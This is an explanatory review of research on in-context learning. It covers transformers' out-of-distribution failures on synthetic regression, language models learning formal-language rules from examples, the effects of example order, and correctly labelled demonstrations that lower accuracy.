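*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* measures variety by the range of tasks as well as their number. Each task is a linear function of ten inputs whose coefficient vector has length 1, so the tasks are points on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained each model on tasks from a cap around one pole. A half-angle of 15° gives a small cap of similar tasks, 90° gives half the sphere and 180° gives all of it. They tested the models with 50 examples on tasks from narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

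Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps had low error everywhere, even for functions that pointed almost directly away from the centre of the training tasks. The threshold stayed near 120° in models with two, three or ten layers, but rose to about 135° when the outputs were noisy. Models also needed enough distinct training tasks, because with too few they memorised the tasks even when the cap was wide.

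In ten dimensions, the sharp threshold at 120° means that full transfer came only after training had covered nearly all the tasks. Most of a ten-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it. However, the threshold was similar in three dimensions, where the same cap covers 75%. Partial transfer also began much earlier, at about 45°, which in ten dimensions covers less than 1% of the surface.

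These results conflict with the simplest Bayesian account. An ideal Bayesian predictor gives no weight to functions outside the cap, so when it is tested on one, it can at best settle on the nearest function inside, as in the two-slope calculation. The trained transformers beat this predictor on unfamiliar tasks because training had failed to reproduce it. Narrow training still helped on familiar tasks, where specialised models outperformed least squares when the prompt had few examples.

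Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, give a general bound on the damage from a shift in tasks. Let π be the distribution of tasks in training and ρ the distribution at test time. Then

```
average error under ρ  ≤  max over tasks (ρ / π)  ×  average error under π
```

The ratio compares how common a task is at test time with how common it was in training. Suppose training slopes are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and test slopes evenly from 0.9 to 1. The test slopes are packed 20 times as densely, so the average error can be at most 20 times as large as in training. If some test slopes exceed 1, the ratio is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. The error can still be low, as it was for the models trained on 120° caps when they were tested on tasks this bound doesn't cover.

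A second result by Azizian and Hasan concerns the ideal Bayesian predictor. Its uncertainty about a new task θ shrinks roughly in proportion to

```
log(1 / π(θ)) / number of examples
```

A task that is rare in training needs more examples in the prompt, but the number rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the task's density. For example, if training slopes follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the density at a slope of 5 is about 0.0000015. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often, has a density of 0.00094 there when scaled to the same variance. The logarithms of the inverse densities are 13.4 and 7.0, so by this term the normal prior needs nearly twice as many examples. If the density is exactly zero, the error may not vanish no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

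Models need more training tasks to learn heavy-tailed distributions well, so adding rare tasks does not always improve performance. In Azizian and Hasan's regression experiments, heavy-tailed training gave lower error under large shifts but higher error under small ones. The advantage under large shifts disappeared when there were few training tasks.

### Two suspects in the architecture

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, argue that the transformer's design contributes to the failure, in addition to limited variety in training. They trained models of the same size as Garg and colleagues' on noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. At test time they kept the inputs in that range but widened the range of the coefficients. The mean squared errors for straight lines, y =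 ax + b, are shown below, with the last row calculated from the set-up.

| Range of coefficients at test time | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Retrained without final normalisation | 0.0000044 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Final normalisation removed after training | 434 | 1,239 | 1,676 | 1,734 | 1,558 |
| Kernel ridge regression (polynomial) | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00021 | 0.00067 | 0.0023 |
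| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 11 | 44 |

Naim and colleagues call this rise in error a cliff. The error at ±3 is nearly 70,000 times the error at ±1, while the error of kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, grows only in proportion to the larger outputs. The last row shows that even at ±10 the transformer has about 60% of the error of always answering zero, so it still gets some information from the examples.

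Garg and colleagues' model tolerated tripled coefficients much better. One likely reason is that they drew coefficients and inputs from normal distributions in 20 dimensions, so the model was trained on a wide range of outputs.

The proposed causes are output saturation and attention concentration. Saturation comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the model's internal vector to a roughly fixed size just before a standard transformer produces its answer. A vector ten times as long therefore comes out almost unchanged. Naim and colleagues prove that this keeps the prediction within a fixed limit, whatever the prompt contains. A straight line has no such limit, so the model must fail to match it somewhere. In their experiments, predictions levelled off at fixed values as the inputs grew.

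Saturation is real, but it cannot be the main cause of the sharp failure on wider ranges, because a model retrained without the final normalisation failed there in almost the same way. That model did slightly better on familiar prompts. Removing the normalisation from an already trained model raised the error to 434 even on familiar prompts, but this proves little about the cause, because the rest of the model had adapted to having it.

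Another test points to a deeper fault. Multiplying every output in a prompt by ten also multiplies the least-squares prediction by ten. The transformers' predictions grew much less, with or without the final normalisation. The failure persisted when the researchers divided the outputs in each prompt by their own scale and multiplied the prediction by that scale afterwards. This is surprising, because the division should return most of these prompts to the training range.

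Attention is the other suspect. An attention head scores every position in the prompt and converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. If the highest score leads all the others by Δ, each of the others gets at most e^(−Δ) times the top weight. Suppose there are 21 positions, and one leads the rest by 2. It receives 27% of the attention. If an unusual input triples all the scores, the lead becomes 6 and the share rises to 95%. Naim and colleagues summarise this with an effective context size:

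```
effective context size = 1 / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)
```

where the a's are the attention weights. Equal weights on n positions give n, and all the weight on one position gives 1. In the invented case, the size falls from about 10 to 1.1. In the real models, the average in the first layer fell to about 1.8 when the test input came from a range nine times as wide as in training. A line takes two examples to determine, and each example occupies two positions, so a head with an effective context of 1.8 uses less than one full example.

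The evidence that concentration causes the failure is incomplete. The measurement comes from prompts with an extreme test input and ordinary examples, which is a different shift from the widened coefficients in the table. Later layers might also recover information that the first layer misses. Flattening a trained model's attention weights did not fix it, and strong flattening made large errors larger. Models trained from the start with flatter attention still failed, as did models with several other attention formulas. Models made only of attention layers failed too, which shows that the failure doesn't require the other components, but not that concentration causes it. Naim and colleagues have shown convincingly that these transformers did not learn regression as a general method, but their two mechanisms only partly explain why.

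### From number pairs to language models

Garg and colleagues warned that the implications for language models needed further study. Regression models differ greatly from language models: a regression model is trained on one kind of prompt, while a language model is trained on an enormous mixture of tasks and usually gets an instruction as well. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) therefore tests separately whether findings carry over to pretrained models, using prompts that describe the task in words and add three solved examples.

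Output saturation probably matters least for moderation. A regression model must express a large number as a single value, so it can't output numbers above the ceiling on that value. A language model can write a large number one digit at a time, and a classifier only has to make one label more probable than another. Attention concentration could carry over to language models more easily, since most of them use the same exponential weighting, but Naim and colleagues did not test large ones. They argue that greater size alone would not remove either mechanism. Garg and colleagues found that larger models usually had much lower error on shifted prompts, though all their models were tiny by current standards.

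Researchers also disagree about whether the failures come from transformers in general or from narrow training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* suggests that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz saw a collapse because their training data lacked variety. It reports a similar, though noisier, transition when training covers a wider range of inputs, but acknowledges that some shifts, such as a change in the type of function, may remain difficult. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) presents a more optimistic view, citing several studies in which transformers trained on large volumes of synthetic tasks generalised well to real ones without retraining. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a model on many synthetic classification tasks. It transferred perfectly to new tasks generated in a similar way, but its success on other tasks depended on how strongly misleading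 features affected those tasks.

The hardest disagreement to settle is whether a model that succeeds has learned an unfamiliar kind of task from its examples. Kossen and colleagues' models learned to tell two authors apart from private messages that could not have been in pretraining. Wang and colleagues answer that pretraining may well have included other authorship tasks, so the kind of task was familiar. That is plausible, but the same could be said of almost any success by a model whose training data nobody can inspect. Experiments with small synthetic models avoid this problem because the training is fully known. They show that a transformer can learn new functions from examples and still fail on a simple change of range, but they cannot show which of a platform's rules would be unfamiliar to a large language model.

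## Formal-language tasks under shifted inputs

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of zeros. Researchers can use such rules to test large language models much as they test the small regression models. They can withhold the rule so that the model has to find it in the examples, and shift the test inputs away from the examples by a known amount. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, De Wynter (2025) did this on an unusually large scale, with nine tasks, 0 to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. The four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) date from 2023 and 2024 and are now outdated.

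### Parity and a measurable shift

In the parity task, the correct label is 1 if a string has an even number of zeros and 0 if it has an odd number. A prompt of plain examples contains only strings and labels, such as these from the paper:

```
0000110010010010000000: 0
00100100001001110010: 0
000010010000110010: 0
```

The strings have 17, 13 and 13 zeros. The prompt doesn't name the task. Looking for the most similar earlier string doesn't help, because changing one digit reverses the correct answer.

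De Wynter's definition of learning adapts PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Let c be the true rule, f the model with its prompt, and D a set of inputs. Then

```
error(f, D) = (number of inputs x in D where f(x) ≠ c(x)) / (size of D)
```

The model has learned the rule if this error is very likely to stay below a chosen limit ε, which is less than one half. This must be true for inputs from any distribution, including ones unlike the distribution P that the examples came from.

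To test this, de Wynter drew the test inputs from a second distribution, Q, and measured the shift as δ = ‖P − Q‖∞, the largest difference between corresponding probabilities in P and Q. A small program writes each parity string digit by digit, choosing each next step with fixed probabilities. If it repeats a digit 90% of the time in the examples and 45% of the time in the test strings, δ is 0.45. The five test sets had δ values of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. The rule never changes, so this is a query shift, and a model that counted zeros correctly would do equally well on all five sets.

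The same δ can change the inputs very differently from task to task. Parity strings average 17 or 18 digits at every δ, but the strings in a task about reversed text grow from 86 to 567 characters. A fall in accuracy on the reversed-text task may be due as much to the inputs' length as to their unfamiliarity.

### What the examples taught

The table shows each task's best average accuracy across the models and the number of examples that produced it. The last column gives the best average when random words replaced the instruction. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score 95%. Guessing gives 50% on every task but the last.

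| Task | Question | Length in characters, δ = 0 to 0.85 | Best average (%) | Examples | Random-word instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 18 to 17 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Pattern matching | Does "abcabb" occur in the string? | 40 to 179 | 94 | 50 | 92 |
| Reversal | Is one half the other half backwards? | 86 to 567 | 61 | 100 | 51 |
| Stack | Do these operations produce this string? | 97 to 263 | 73 | 50 | 56 |
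| Hamiltonian path | Does the path visit every point once? | 695 to 851 (graph) | 89 | 100 | 68 |
| Maze, complete | Do the moves join two parts of a path? | 174 to 178 | 77 | 100 | 74 |
| Maze, solve | Do the moves lead to the exit? | 429 to 498 | 63 | 50 | 54 |
| Vending machine, verify | Is the final balance right? | 105 to 128 | 81 | 10 | 78 |
| Vending machine, sum | What is the final balance? | not given | 16 | 5 | 8 |

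Seven of the nine best averages needed 50 or 100 examples, far more than the handful in a typical few-shot prompt. (The averages for reversal, stack and Hamiltonian path leave out at least one model that ran out of tokens.)

The random-word prompts began with sentences such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" but kept the real examples. With enough examples, they came within three points of the best ordinary prompt on parity, pattern matching, completing a maze and verifying a balance. De Wynter counts most of the other tasks as near matches too, because the results varied widely between models. This judgment is generous, since the average fell by 21 points on Hamiltonian paths and 17 on the stack task, and was no better than guessing on reversal.

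Adding examples improved GPT-4o's accuracy much more when the prompt had no written description of the task. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.4 points per step (from 2 examples to 5, then to 10, and so on up to 100) with examples alone, but by only 1.4 points with a description. The description for parity states the rule outright, so the examples added little information.

This resolves the apparent conflict with Min and colleagues' random-label experiment. Their models had already learned in pretraining what a positive review was, so the prompt did not have to supply the mapping. A model may also have learned about parity in pretraining, but a list of bare strings does not identify parity as the task, so the examples have to do so unless an instruction does.

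Some of the gain from plain examples comes only from better formatting. De Wynter scored unreadable answers as zero, and models often gave such answers when they had two examples and no instruction. Scores with plain examples averaged 43% under this rule and 53% when unreadable answers were left out. Scores well above 50% without a usable instruction are stronger evidence of learning. One such score was 77% on maze completion with 100 plain examples, the best result of any prompt on that task.

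Even those scores do not prove that a model learned the intended rule. On pattern matching, a nearest-neighbour program, which labels a new string by copying the label of the most similar stored strings, reached 87%. The strings must therefore contain clues other than the pattern, perhaps including their length. GPT-4o also did about as well when every example had the same label, which is odd if it was learning by comparing the two classes. The study has no direct counterpart to the 2022 experiment because its random-label control also randomised the test answers, so no method could have beaten chance.

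Pretraining still mattered. A small Qwen 2 model with random weights produced gibberish and scored zero on all five tasks that de Wynter gave it. After training, it scored 73.5% on pattern matching with 20 plain examples.

The best average scores for pattern matching and solving a maze differ by 31 points, even though a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can do either task in one pass. De Wynter infers that the models have no general method for such problems. The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because tasks in the same formal class can differ in difficulty. A maze takes about ten times as many characters as a pattern-matching string, and the model has to follow a path through two dimensions.

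### Why chain of thought lost the most

De Wynter summarised the effect of the shift by fitting a straight line to each prompt type's accuracy on the five test sets. The slope is the average change in accuracy from one test set to the next. For example, accuracies of 60, 58, 57, 56 and 54% give a slope of −1.4. The paper does not give the slope's unit, but its standard deviations are consistent with percentage points per step, so the last column here assumes that unit.

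| Prompt | Slope as examples increase | Slope as the shift increases | Implied change from δ = 0 to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain examples | 8.3 | −0.4 | −1.6 points |
| Written description | 4.4 | −0.5 | −2.0 points |
| Description with program code | 4.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 points |
| Automatically optimised instruction | 5.4 | −0.5 | −2.0 points |
| Chain of thought | 3.3 | −1.4 | −5.6 points |
| Random-word instruction | 11 | −0.2 | −0.8 points |

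Each example in the chain-of-thought prompts includes the steps that lead to its answer. This format had the best average in four of the nine tasks, more than any other format, but lost the most accuracy under the shift. GPT-4o's slope was −2.7, a drop of almost 11 points across the five test sets. De Wynter also calls automatically optimised instructions brittle, but their average slope is no worse than that of an ordinary description.

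The slope measures how much accuracy changes as the inputs shift, so a prompt that does poorly on all inputs can still have a flat slope. When de Wynter replaced the words in the worked steps with random ones as well, the slope was 0.0, but accuracy averaged only 23%.

De Wynter's explanation is that chain of thought makes a model adapt more closely to the examples, including patterns that do not hold elsewhere. A worked example shows a procedure for strings like those in the prompt, and the model may copy features of it that suit only those strings. This is plausible, but the scoring may explain part of the loss more simply. On a yes-or-no task, a model that answers directly is right half the time even if it is guessing, while a model whose chain of thought breaks off before the answer scores zero.

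Longer inputs make such failures more likely. The worked example for pattern matching uses roughly 20 tokens per character. At that rate, a typical unshifted string needs about 800 tokens and a typical string at δ = 0.85 needs about 3,600, but de Wynter capped chain-of-thought answers at 1,024. The cap may explain why chain of thought produced the lowest average on pattern matching, a task that models nearly solved with other prompts. It is unclear how much truncation contributed, because de Wynter excluded some failures caused by running out of tokens from the aggregate figures. But when he excluded all unreadable answers, the sensitivity of chain of thought became "hard to spot".

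The slope of −1.4 also has a standard deviation of 1.9. The study is therefore a good reason to test chain-of-thought prompts on longer and less familiar inputs, but it does not show that the reasoning itself fails to transfer.

### A strict standard for learning

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. This conclusion partly reflects his strict definition of learning. In standard PAC learning, training and test inputs come from the same unknown distribution. De Wynter describes his version as a rewording, but it requires success on every other distribution too, which is much harder to satisfy. The conventional programs he tested for comparison, such as decision trees, also lost accuracy under the shift on every task except parity. He trained each of them on 2,000 examples, so their better scores on some tasks do not show that they learn more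 from the same data.

The definition also does not specify a value for ε. Most prompts lost about two points of accuracy over the whole range of shifts, which would count as a failure only if their accuracy had started just above the limit. Low accuracy at δ = 0 is a larger problem for these prompts than the shift.

Some of that low accuracy comes from the limit on output rather than a failure to learn. Outside the chain-of-thought conditions, models could write no more than three tokens, so they had to answer without working anything out. GPT-4o averaged only 56% even with prompts that described the task. A person who knows the parity rule would also make mistakes judging a long string at a glance.

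De Wynter excluded reasoning models, predicting that they would do better but still be brittle. Later evidence is limited. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that accuracy fell as formal languages became more complex, that step-by-step reasoning helped, and that even OpenAI's o3 had only modest accuracy on the hardest classes. But o3 dates from 2025, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

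*MatheMagic* (2025) tested whether models could infer altered rules of arithmetic from examples. GPT-5, a reasoning model, improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, while two very small Qwen2.5 models learned nothing. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion weights, scored 81.7% when given the rule without examples, compared with 51.3% when given 512 examples without the rule.

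In the abstract on Microsoft's website, de Wynter calls in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm" with limits, but the abstract of the paper's latest version does not include that phrase.

### From a hundred examples to thousands

Many-shot prompting puts dozens to thousands of examples in a prompt. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for it in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. De Wynter reports that they found more examples improved performance on natural-language and artificial problems, though their main results came from a single model. In his own experiments, performance peaked at 50 to 100 examples, which he regards as independent support for their finding.

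In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) mainly tested models with about 7 billion weights. Their five classification datasets had between 6 and 151 labels, which included many kinds of request a bank's customers might make. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised one Llama-2 model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 points, and by 50.8 on one dataset. Ten examples can show at most ten labels, so large gains are unsurprising on the dataset with 151. Two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, stopped improving much sooner on that dataset, and some of their gain came from learning which labels were allowed.

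More examples can help because the model learns a rule or because the prompt is more likely to contain an example close to the test input. Bertsch and colleagues favour the second explanation for their tasks. Accuracy hardly fell when only the test input could attend to all the examples and most examples could not attend to one another. Choosing examples similar to each input also mattered less as prompts grew. On the banking requests, its advantage over random selection shrank from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500.

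Finding a close match works well for bank requests, since customers who send similar messages usually want the same thing. It fails on parity, where two nearly identical strings can have opposite labels. Both the many-shot results and de Wynter's show that a few examples are often not enough, but they don't show the same kind of learning. A moderation prompt with 1,000 past decisions could handle posts similar to the ones already reviewed and still fail on a new form of abuse.

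### Does the order of examples matter?

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried four example film reviews in all 24 possible orders. With the same model and reviews, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Bad orders usually made the model favour one label heavily. One order gave GPT-2 XL 88.7% accuracy but the next smaller GPT-2 only 51.6%. The largest GPT-3 was very stable on film reviews, but its accuracy still varied when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Adding examples did not remove the variation between orders in GPT-2 models.

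De Wynter, by contrast, reports that shuffling the examples barely changed average accuracy and that the same prompt types remained the best. On the reversal task, for instance, the best average was 64% with shuffled examples and 61% with the original order.

Lu and colleagues compared one fixed order with another, while de Wynter compared one fixed order with a fresh shuffle for every test input, which averages over good and bad orders. Suppose half of all orders give 90% and half give 50%. Shuffling each time gives about 70%, and so does the average of many fixed orders across tasks and models, even though any single order is 20 points away from it. One of de Wynter's own results suggests such an effect, with GPT-4o's best chain-of-thought score on the stack task at 71% in the original order and 92% with shuffling. His data support the claim that order matters little on average, but not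 that a particular prompt is safe from a bad order.

More recent models seem less sensitive to the order of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 10 sets of examples in 10 orders each, using open models with up to 27 billion weights and GPT-5 nano. Reordering a set changed accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, almost as much as choosing a different set (2.3). This is far below the gap of 35 points or more in the 2021 experiment, although the 2025 prompts had more examples, between 8 and 28. About 250 labelled test cases were enough to find good orders, but an order that worked on one set of mathematics problems gave no advantage on another.

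In ordinary classification, longer prompts further reduce the effect of example order. Bertsch and colleagues found that reshuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as reshuffling 10. But sorting 1,169 examples by label lowered one model's score by 25.7 points, so a moderation team would do better to mix hateful and harmless posts than to group them. With worked solutions, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that order mattered more as examples were added.

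### Two rules that fit the same sentences

Artificial strings remove most of the knowledge a model could bring from pretraining, so the same weakness might not appear in ordinary English. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2024) tested this with grammar in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. In one task, the model had to turn a statement such as "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" into the question "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?"

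All eight examples in the prompt fitted two rules for turning a statement into a question. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a shortcut moves whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence. The rules give different questions for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks." The correct question begins with "Haven't", but the shortcut produces one that begins with "Have". A model that relies on the shortcut would score 100% on sentences like the examples and 0% on sentences like this one.

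The models, now outdated, came from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families. Most did well on sentences like the examples, but their accuracy on sentences unlike them varied widely, and model size did not explain the differences. Models with more program code in their pretraining generally did better, perhaps because code also has nested structure. Adding worked steps to the examples tended to raise accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences but not on unfamiliar ones.

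The pattern was clearer in a task about whether one sentence implies another. The eight examples came from a standard dataset, and the test sentences came from HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge near the actor slept" contains the words "the actor slept" but does not imply that the actor slept. The table shows accuracy for each correct answer, without and with worked steps in the examples.

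| Accuracy (%) | Implied, no steps | Implied, with steps | Not implied, no steps | Not implied, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 97 | 64 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 97 | 91 | 57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94 | 98 | 68 | 51 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 97 | 81 | 59 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 100 | 39 | 46 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 68 | 69 | 79 |

With worked steps, most models, though not Flan-PaLM or CodeLlama, answered "implied" more often, which improved their accuracy where that was the correct answer and lowered it elsewhere. Truncation is an unlikely cause because the answers were short, so the results give de Wynter's explanation some support that his own experiment could not. Mueller and colleagues point out that anyone who tuned a prompt using only familiar cases, or only overall accuracy, could miss the problem.

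The grammar experiment differs from parity in that the models had seen vast numbers of correct English questions in pretraining. This should have favored the correct rule, but some models still followed the shortcut. The examples fit both rules, so these errors show which rule a model follows when the evidence is ambiguous, not whether it would ignore examples that contradicted the shortcut. The moderation prompt about reclaimed slurs had the same flaw, since every allowed slur appeared in the first person. Adding a hateful first-person post to that prompt would distinguish the two rules, but adding more examples of the original kind would not.

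## Correct examples that lower accuracy

An example can have the right answer and still push a model towards the wrong rule. Qiu and colleagues tested this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, published in May 2026, by rewriting the inputs in a prompt while keeping every answer correct. One model's accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell from 100% to 57%.

### Changing the input and keeping the answer right

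The researchers edit an example's input, then label it with the correct answer for the edited text. For example, adding "I can't say" to "this film is wonderful" changes the label from positive to negative. In logic and mathematics, the edits don't change the answer. The researchers add distracting statements to a logic problem and shuffle its premises, or add irrelevant numbers to a word problem. In one problem about marbles, they add the marbles' weights. A similar, invented problem is "Ana has 12 marbles and gives away 5. Each marble weighs 4 grams. How many are left?" The answer is 7 with or without the second sentence.

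People can disagree about whether an edited example is still correct, since someone who can't call a film wonderful may still have found it good. The film sentences come from AdvGLUE, a collection of deliberately difficult test sentences. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that around 90% of automatically altered sentences had changed their meaning or misled human annotators, so they filtered heavily. Qiu and colleagues' labels seem mostly sound, because the best model agreed with 97.3% of them without seeing any examples.

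### The utility of an example

The first section gave Qiu and colleagues' measure of an example's usefulness, or utility: the expected error without it minus the expected error with it. The value depends on the test inputs. Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, one of them negated, and removing the negated one has these effects (the numbers are invented):

| Test inputs | Error with the example | Error without it | Utility |
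|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reviews | 10% | 7% | −3 points |
| Negated reviews | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

If one test review in ten is negated, the example's overall utility is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 10 = −1.7 points, so the prompt is better without it, even though its label is correct. If half are negated, the utility is +3.5 points. The utility becomes positive when about 23% of the reviews are negated.

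Other work also finds that an example's usefulness is hard to judge by looking at it. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) estimated the effect of individual examples on LLaMA-13B. The best and worst examples for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, differed by 16.3 points in accuracy. On another task, the estimates had little or no association with the traits that earlier research had linked to good and bad training examples. In robot control, *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) reports that choosing demonstrations by their measured effect beat choosing those most similar to the new case by about 11 points over 19 tasks.

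In their main experiments, Qiu and colleagues replace ordinary examples with altered ones rather than removing examples one at a time, so any drop in accuracy reflects both the harm from the new examples and the loss of the old ones.

### Film reviews with 32 examples

In the sentiment experiment, each prompt held 32 examples. The researchers altered anywhere from none to all of them and left the test sentences unchanged. The table gives average accuracy over 100 random runs. In the last column, neutral factual sentences replace all the example inputs.

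| Accuracy (%) | No examples | 0% altered | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | All neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
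| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
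| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With every example altered, seven of the 15 models scored at least five points lower than with no examples. Badly formatted answers cannot explain the drop, because the models could output only the two allowed labels.

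Most of the drop in accuracy occurred when few or no ordinary examples remained. Altering half of the examples lowered no model's accuracy by more than five points. In a separate set of runs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.5% with four ordinary examples among the 32 and 66.0% with none.

Averaging over 100 runs evens out the luck of which examples were drawn, but not the choice of test sentences. The test set probably had only about 110 sentences, because every score without examples is a multiple of 1/110. Most models labelled nearly all of these sentences correctly without examples, so the experiment could detect harm from adding examples but not much benefit.

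### Neutral sentences as a control

A model might do badly with altered examples simply because the ordinary ones are missing, because the prompt is long, or because it no longer recognises the task. The neutral sentences test these explanations. They contain no sentiment, but the prompt keeps its layout, labels and repeated instruction to answer "positive" or "negative".

For most models, the neutral sentences did little or no harm. Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.1% with them and 66.0% with altered reviews, and Gemma 4 2B scored 100.0% and 83.2%. So the content of the altered reviews must cause most of the loss in these models. (Unrelated text lowered accuracy more in the 2022 experiment, but those prompts had no instruction.) The older Llama 2 models fit this pattern less well. The 7B model lost 14 points with neutral sentences, a third of its loss with altered reviews, and the 13B model did slightly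 worse with neutral sentences than with altered reviews.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, also separates the effect of the examples' content from that of prompt length. Llama 3.3 70B classified Ukrainian-language news with 58.3% accuracy without examples and 55.9% with them. When he left the examples in the prompt but blocked the model's final position from attending to them, accuracy rose to 59.3%. This again suggests that the examples' content lowered accuracy, though the original drop amounts to about five of the 204 test items.

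### Altering the test sentences as well

The second control makes the test inputs match the examples by altering both in the same way. If altered examples were just bad examples, garbled or mislabelled, they should hurt here too. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Accuracy on altered sentences (%) | No examples | Ordinary examples | 25% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
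| Llama 2 7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.8 | 80.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 42.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 24.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 66.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

Eleven of the 15 models did better with altered examples than with ordinary ones. For those models, the altered examples were informative, and they lowered accuracy in the first experiment because they didn't match the test sentences.

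The results for ordinary examples deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Using ordinary, correctly labelled reviews as examples lowered accuracy on altered sentences by 19 points or more in eight of the 15 models. Qwen2.5 32B, which had made no mistakes on plain sentences, fell from 79.1% to 37.3% on altered ones. This is probably the more common danger in practice, because people tend to write typical examples and then receive atypical inputs. For instance, a moderation prompt with many blunt insults as examples could make a model worse at judging a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

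Mixing altered and plain examples often avoided the problem. With eight altered examples among the 32, Qwen2.5 32B scored 85.2% on altered sentences and still scored 100.0% on plain ones. Llama 2 7B gained only four points from the same mixture.

### Does "contextual evidence shift" explain the harm?

Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to what they call contextual evidence shift. In their account, a model uses its examples as evidence about the cases it will be given. If most of the examples are negated reviews, it judges reviews in a way that suits negated ones and gets plain ones wrong.

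The model need not count every example equally. If example i has weight wᵢ and the weights sum to 1, the effective share of altered evidence is

```
m = sum of wᵢ over the altered examples
```

Suppose a model gives four examples weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Altering only the last example affects 40% of the total weight, even though it is just a quarter of the examples. Differences in how models weight examples could explain why the same prompt harms one model and not another.

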